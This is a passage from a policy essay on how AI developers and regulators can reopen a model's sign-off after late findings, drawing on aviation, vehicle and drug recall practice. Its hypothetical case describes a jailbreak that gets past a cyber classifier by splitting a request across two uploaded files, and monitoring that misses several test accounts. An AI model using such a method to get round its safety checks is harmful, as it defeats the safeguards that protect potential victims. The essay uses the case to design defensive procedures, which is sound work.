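Suppose the company that signs off on 24 March and launches on 31 March does so in 2027, when New York's law will be in force. It has signed the European code, takes part in the federal testing framework, and runs the model on its own servers. On 29 March, a tester finds a jailbreak that makes the model plan and carry out break-ins at companies with ordinary defences.

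Under the European code, the company can launch on 31 March only if it still finds the risks acceptable. Its Model Report is due by launch and must justify the decision, so the company can't send its 24 March version unchanged. If it needs more time, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report with the justification. Even with the extension, the company must decide that the risks are acceptable before it launches.

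In California, the company must follow its own framework and publish its report on the model by launch. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company may break it by publishing its old assessment unchanged if the jailbreak bears on such a risk. Because nobody has been hurt, the company has no incident to report in either state, and the federal order doesn't require it to tell the officials who tested the model. It could therefore launch without any American authority learning of the jailbreak.

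Now suppose the tester finds the same jailbreak on 2 April, two days after launch. The company has reasonable grounds to believe that its European justification has been undermined, so it must repeat the assessment and update the report. If it confirms the update on 20 April, it has five business days to get it to the AI Office, which may not receive it until nearly four weeks after the discovery. The Commission could ask for information or a restriction sooner, but only if it learned of the problem. In the United States, the company still has no incident to report.

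On 6 April, the company learns that a criminal has used the jailbreak to steal customer records from a hospital supplier. This is a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, so the initial report is due by 11 April. California's definition probably doesn't cover the theft, because nobody was injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. New York's law closely follows California's and probably doesn't cover it either.

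The US government could still use export controls, before or after launch, if officials regarded the jailbreak as a threat to national security. Under US rules, the company may have no duty to tell anyone about the failure, but it could within hours lose the right to offer the model to foreigners if officials hear about it from someone else.

### Speed and secrecy against published rules

There are good reasons to let a government act quickly and in private. A criminal can use a jailbreak within hours, whereas a public hearing takes weeks and may teach other attackers the technique. Some evidence comes from spies or from tests on classified systems. Keeping a test secret also stops developers from training their models to pass it. In *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026), a White House official defended withholding even the unclassified part of the federal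 framework, saying the government wasn't going to "broadcast" such material to everyone. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, argues that no single company should have the discretion to release systems that undermine national security. It compares government evaluation before release with the oversight of aviation, medicines and nuclear power.

However, those industries mostly work under published rules. According to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House would not disclose what its framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't check its model against it before launch. It also can't fix a fault that officials won't describe, which was the complaint from Anthropic's side over Fable 5.

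Companies also have difficulty challenging such controls in court because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for these controls, from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies. A company can still bring some claims, such as that an order violates the Constitution, but it can't easily get a judge to review whether the evidence justified the decision.

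European developers have more protection. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page shows that the AI Act gives them the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety. Under that regulation, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case, it can act immediately, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

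Europe's record so far gives some support to concerns about delay. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December. But its enforcement powers began only in August, nobody had asked it to pull a dangerous model from public use, and the urgent procedure remains untested on an AI model.

A government can more easily justify keeping its evidence secret than its standard for recalling a model. It can publish how dangerous a model must be to warrant a recall without revealing its sources or its test questions. OpenAI already publishes its definition of a Critical cyber capability, and this hasn't shown anyone how to build an attack. Officials could show the classified evidence to company staff with security clearance, and to a judge if the company appeals. A government can also act quickly under public rules. The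 European procedure allows an authority to restrict a model the same day and hear the developer's objections afterwards.

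## What would make retraction routine

Hundreds of times a year, regulators and manufacturers correct aircraft, cars and medicines that are already in use, usually without taking them off the market. Their experience suggests ways to make AI companies more ready to reopen a sign-off, but few of the proposed reforms have had a real trial at an AI company.

### How often other fields correct products in use

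An airworthiness directive is a binding order to inspect, repair or change the operation of an aircraft type that a regulator has already approved. According to its *CAAR 2024*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued 296 in 2024, including revisions and corrections, and 20 emergency directives. It issued 1,830 certificates the same year.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) probably issues about as many directives. It appears to number them in sequence, and the numbers rose by 306 during 2025, from 22915 for one published on 2 January (FAA, 2026) to 23221 for one published on 29 December (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Leonardo S.p.A. Helicopters*, 2025).

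Aviation regulators often act before they have a full answer. In October 2024, EASA issued an emergency directive about excessive play in a helicopter bearing. The FAA ordered a one-time measurement the following January, and its records show that it was still working on the fault in February 2026. Regulators treat software faults the same way. On 28 November 2025, EASA issued an emergency directive for the Airbus A320 family because a software update had introduced a weakness that had shown up in a safety event on 30 October, according to Sassofia (2025), a training company.

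In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle usually repairs the fault for free, so a recall is closer to amending a sign-off than to withdrawing an AI model. NHTSA (2026), the road safety regulator, counted 997 recalls in 2025. Of these, 891 covered a total of 29.3 million vehicles, and the rest covered tyres, child seats and other equipment.

The most common correction for medicines is a change to the label, the official information for doctors and patients. *Mission Critical Update* (2025), an article on the health news site MedShadow, counted 773 updates in the FDA's database of safety-related label changes in the 13 months to March 2025, about 59 a month.

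### Are corrections common because they are mild?

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 had a later safety event, such as a new boxed warning, but only three were withdrawn for safety reasons. One explanation is that regulators reopen approvals readily because they can respond with something milder than withdrawal.

Cancer drugs show the same pattern. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, and 33 received new warnings or precautions, but only two left the market for safety reasons. Nine of the 36 later gained approval for additional uses, so a correction did not rule out further approvals.

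These figures would look much the same if most faults were small enough for a warning to deal with. A better test would compare the same regulator with and without a mild remedy. According to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* (2025), a 2007 law let the FDA order label changes and set deadlines for them, whereas before it had relied on manufacturers to make them voluntarily. If mild remedies encourage reopening, the FDA should have reopened more approvals after 2007. The study by Downing and colleagues covers both periods, but its totals don't separate them, so the explanation remains plausible but unproven.

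The cancer drugs also show that full withdrawal is not always rare. The FDA had given all 52 accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence on the condition that it later confirms the benefit. Eleven had been withdrawn by the time of the study, mostly for reasons other than safety. Weak early evidence would lead to more failures under any system, but these approvals also required the drug to pass a later test.

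### Makena

Even with such a test, withdrawal can take years if the manufacturer resists. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, and required a study to confirm that it worked. In 2019, the study found no benefit. In 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval. The manufacturer, Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022 (dates from the FDA's announcement of the decision).

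According to the presiding officer's report, published by the FDA, both sides and members of the public made presentations at the hearing, and an advisory committee voted. Both sides could comment on the report until 6 March 2023. On 6 April, the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval with immediate effect. According to Fortune (2023), it was the first time the agency had forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market. In earlier cases, manufacturers had withdrawn their drugs voluntarily.

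The wait for the Makena hearing took about two years, and everything after it took less than six months. Doctors could prescribe the drug throughout. As with lecanemab, weighing the evidence was the shorter part of the process. The possibility of a partial remedy may also have slowed the process. BioPharma Dive describes a long debate after the 2019 study about whether the drug might still help particular groups of women.

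Congress changed how the FDA withdraws accelerated approvals in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The Act replaced the formal hearing with notice, a meeting with officials, a written appeal and public comment. The FDA can also require a drug's confirmatory study to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, manufacturers will probably still have an adequate chance to propose solutions before they lose an approval.

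An AI company should decide at sign-off, before any dispute arises, who will hear objections to a retraction and how long they have to do so. It should keep the affected function off while objections are being heard.

### Expiry dates, final checks and triggers

If sign-offs had an expiry date, a company would lose permission to offer a model unless someone renewed its sign-off. *R-BED* proposes this, and the European code's six-monthly updates are a weaker version. The record of accelerated approval gives expiry some indirect support, but scheduled reviews can run late. In 2023, EASA approved only 59% of its end-of-cycle reports on aircraft design organisations within two months of the due date, although the figure rose to 84% in 2024. An AI company with a similar backlog might renew every sign-off without reviewing it, especially if hospitals depended on the model. Expiry also doesn't address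 findings that arrive between sign-off and launch.

A short final check would cover those days. On the morning of the launch, a release manager would ask named people, including outside testers, whether they have learned anything that might have changed the sign-off. Auditors ask similar questions up to the date of their report, and NASA held a longer review before Starliner flew. The check fails if a warning doesn't reach the people in charge, as happened before the Challenger launch. Replies should therefore go in writing to someone who can stop the launch, and a missing reply should not count as "nothing to report".

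The experiments with executives give written triggers better support, at least when someone other than the decision-maker sets them. OpenAI already uses one to pause training and testing jobs. For Makena, the FDA had specified the study that would test the drug but no immediate consequence if it failed, so the failed study led only to a proposal and a long argument. A trigger needs a consequence that takes effect at once, such as a hold on the launch. Staff must also be free to act on a warning that no trigger covers.

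### Who can stop a release, and who decides what happens next

The studies of executives and banks support giving a reopened decision to someone who did not sign the original. The drug Makena is a partial counterexample, because the drug centre that approved it also proposed withdrawing it. But the centre had evidence from a failed trial and no product to sell. Even so, the 2022 law requires a manufacturer's written appeal to go to an official who took no part in the proposed withdrawal. In an AI company, a second decision-maker could fail if they knew too little about the model or reported to the executive who wants to launch it.

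One person can be allowed to stop a release even if several must agree to restart it. O'Brien and colleagues describe Amazon's customer service agents, who can pull a product from sale after reports of defects. They also cite the COVID-19 trials that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused after participants fell ill. The company or an independent safety board could pause a trial before anyone knew whether the product had caused the illness. Restarting required an investigation, a recommendation from the board and a review by regulators, and AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one trial.

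These examples show that the arrangement can work, but not how often people use it well. An employee who expects a bad performance review for a false alarm will not use the power. If restarting takes weeks, even a brave employee will hesitate to use it, so each hold needs an early deadline for deciding whether to lift it.

### Rehearsals, published counts and protection for people who report

O'Brien and colleagues want staff to practise responding to likely and high-consequence events, and to unforeseen faults. They cite Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said preparation had played a key part in reducing bureaucracy when the company repaired its Bing chatbot after users complained. That is one executive's view of his own company, but the reasoning is sound. A team that has moved users to the previous model before will know how long it takes and which customers it disrupts,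 though it would learn much less from rehearsing on a quiet night with plenty of spare servers.

If companies published how many sign-offs they reopened, reopening would look ordinary and a company that never did it would stand out. A low count could mean safe models or inattentive reviewers, though, so each company should also publish how many late findings it received, what it decided about each and how long that took. Someone outside the company needs to watch for gaps in the record. In 2025, MedShadow noticed that the FDA's label database had 92 updates for March but none for April as of April 24.

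Late evidence can change a sign-off only if the person who has it reports it. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, received 700 confidential safety reports in 2024, and the number has grown each year, which suggests that people trust the channel. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Neither EASA's channel nor the California law ensures that anyone reads a report in time. EASA's technical staff took 4.7 days on average to start investigating the safety occurrences reported to them, within their ten-day target. At that speed, an AI company that learned of a fault five days before launch would start investigating it about seven hours before launch.

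### Objections

*Reviewers may sign more easily if they can change their minds later.* O'Brien and colleagues have a similar worry, that competition may lead companies to play down risks before release and rely too much on corrections afterwards. Accelerated approval of drugs openly accepts weaker evidence at the start in return for a later test. But withdrawal can be slow, and the drug Makena stayed on sale for more than three years after it failed its test. A company should therefore relax its standard only for harms it can undo, and only after it has shown in a rehearsal that it can withdraw the model quickly.

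Frequent stops may make people indifferent to them, and the false-alarm arithmetic makes this a serious concern for those who read alerts. Car recall data are somewhat reassuring. According to NHTSA, annual vehicle recalls rose from 771 in 2014 to 950 in 2024, and the average share of recalled vehicles that owners had repaired rose from 66.7% to 73.4%, with ups and downs in between. However, each owner hears only about her own car, whereas a safety team sees every alarm. The team needs first steps that take little time and effort, such as a two-day retest, more than it needs fewer reports.

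*Companies may avoid looking for evidence that would force them to act.* Car makers began 789 of the 891 vehicle recalls in 2025 without NHTSA's influence, so companies do report faults on their own. But the 102 recalls that NHTSA influenced covered slightly more than half of the vehicles, averaging about 145,000 each compared with 18,000 for the others. Regulators may concentrate on big problems, or manufacturers may be slower to admit expensive ones. Either way, voluntary searching is not enough for the largest faults. Outside testers need access to the AI model, and companies should face a heavier penalty for a fault they chose not to look for than for one they reported.

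*A rival may gain from another company's pause.* This concern, like Anthropic's case against pausing alone, matters much less for a two-day hold. For costlier withdrawals, O'Brien and colleagues suggest borrowing from shipping, where owners pool large losses in mutual insurance clubs. An AI version could pay part of the losses of a member that had to withdraw a model. It would need rules to stop careless companies from relying on careful ones to cover their losses, and it couldn't replace customers who had left for good.

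Customers need stable products, but most corrections needn't surprise them. In aviation, for example, only a small fraction of the directives EASA issued in 2024 were emergency directives. O'Brien and colleagues suggest different compensation for different customers, such as credits for individual subscribers and payment for business losses. But compensation won't keep a hospital's software running, so safety-critical customers still need backup plans.

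### A one-page procedure, as an illustration

The procedure below combines the better-supported proposals. It is an illustration, and so are its time limits, which no experiment has tested.

| Time limit | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after the report | Duty safety lead | Logs the report and asks whether it might have changed the sign-off. If so, opens a reopening. Can hold the launch, or restrict a live function, without asking anyone. |
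| 6 hours | A tester who did not work on the original review | Tries to reproduce the finding. |
| 12 hours | Reopening chair, a senior employee who neither signed nor manages the product | Judges the strength of the finding, then reads the sign-off and hears the original reviewers. |
| 24 hours | Engineering lead | Tests a repair or restriction. After launch, also prepares the previous model to take over. |
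| 30 hours | Reopening chair | Confirms, amends or retracts the sign-off in writing. Until she does, the hold stays in force. |
| 2 hours before launch | Release manager | Gets a written answer from each person on a list: has anything new come up? |
| 30 days | Records officer | Publishes the outcome and how long it took. |

Only the chair can lift a hold. The chief executive can overrule her, but must send the board written reasons first.

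Suppose the company from the earlier examples plans to launch at 10 a.m. on 31 March. Thirty-six hours before launch, an outside tester reports a new jailbreak. He split a request between two uploaded files, which got it past the cyber classifier, and the model wrote a working attack on a test server.

At 10:40 p.m., the duty safety lead checks the written triggers. One covers any method that defeats the classifier on several kinds of request, but the tester has shown that this method works on only one. She holds the launch anyway, because the report might have changed the sign-off had it arrived earlier. By 3 a.m., a second tester has reproduced the attack in 14 of 20 attempts.

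At 9 a.m. on 30 March, the chair judges that such a report is ten times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. She waits until then to open the sign-off, which records a 2% chance that the model is unsafe and a 5% threshold for holding the launch. The new estimate is 17%, so the hold stays. The original reviewers object that account monitoring would catch a real attacker. She asks for a test, and the monitoring flags only six of ten test accounts.

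Meanwhile, the engineers retrain the classifier to block the reported method, but a tester gets past it with a variation within two hours. They then switch off file uploads. By 9 p.m., testers have made 300 attempts without uploads, using many variations, and all have failed. The chair estimates that a model that was still unsafe would pass this test about one time in ten, while a safe one would almost always pass. That brings the probability that the model is unsafe back down to about 2%.

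At 11 p.m., 25 hours after the report, she amends the sign-off. The model can launch on time without file uploads, and the approval expires on 30 April unless someone renews it.

At 8 a.m. on 31 March, the release manager collects the final answers. An engineer at a cloud company that also hosts the model reports that the cloud company's copy still accepts uploads. Everyone else replies that nothing has changed. The release manager launches the model on the developer's own service at 10 a.m. and keeps it off the cloud platform until the engineer corrects the setting that afternoon.

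The invented fault is easy to fix, because switching off file uploads stops the attack. If the attack had also worked through typed messages, the chair would have had to delay the launch. She would also have had to delay an open-weight release, because anyone who downloaded the model could switch file uploads back on.
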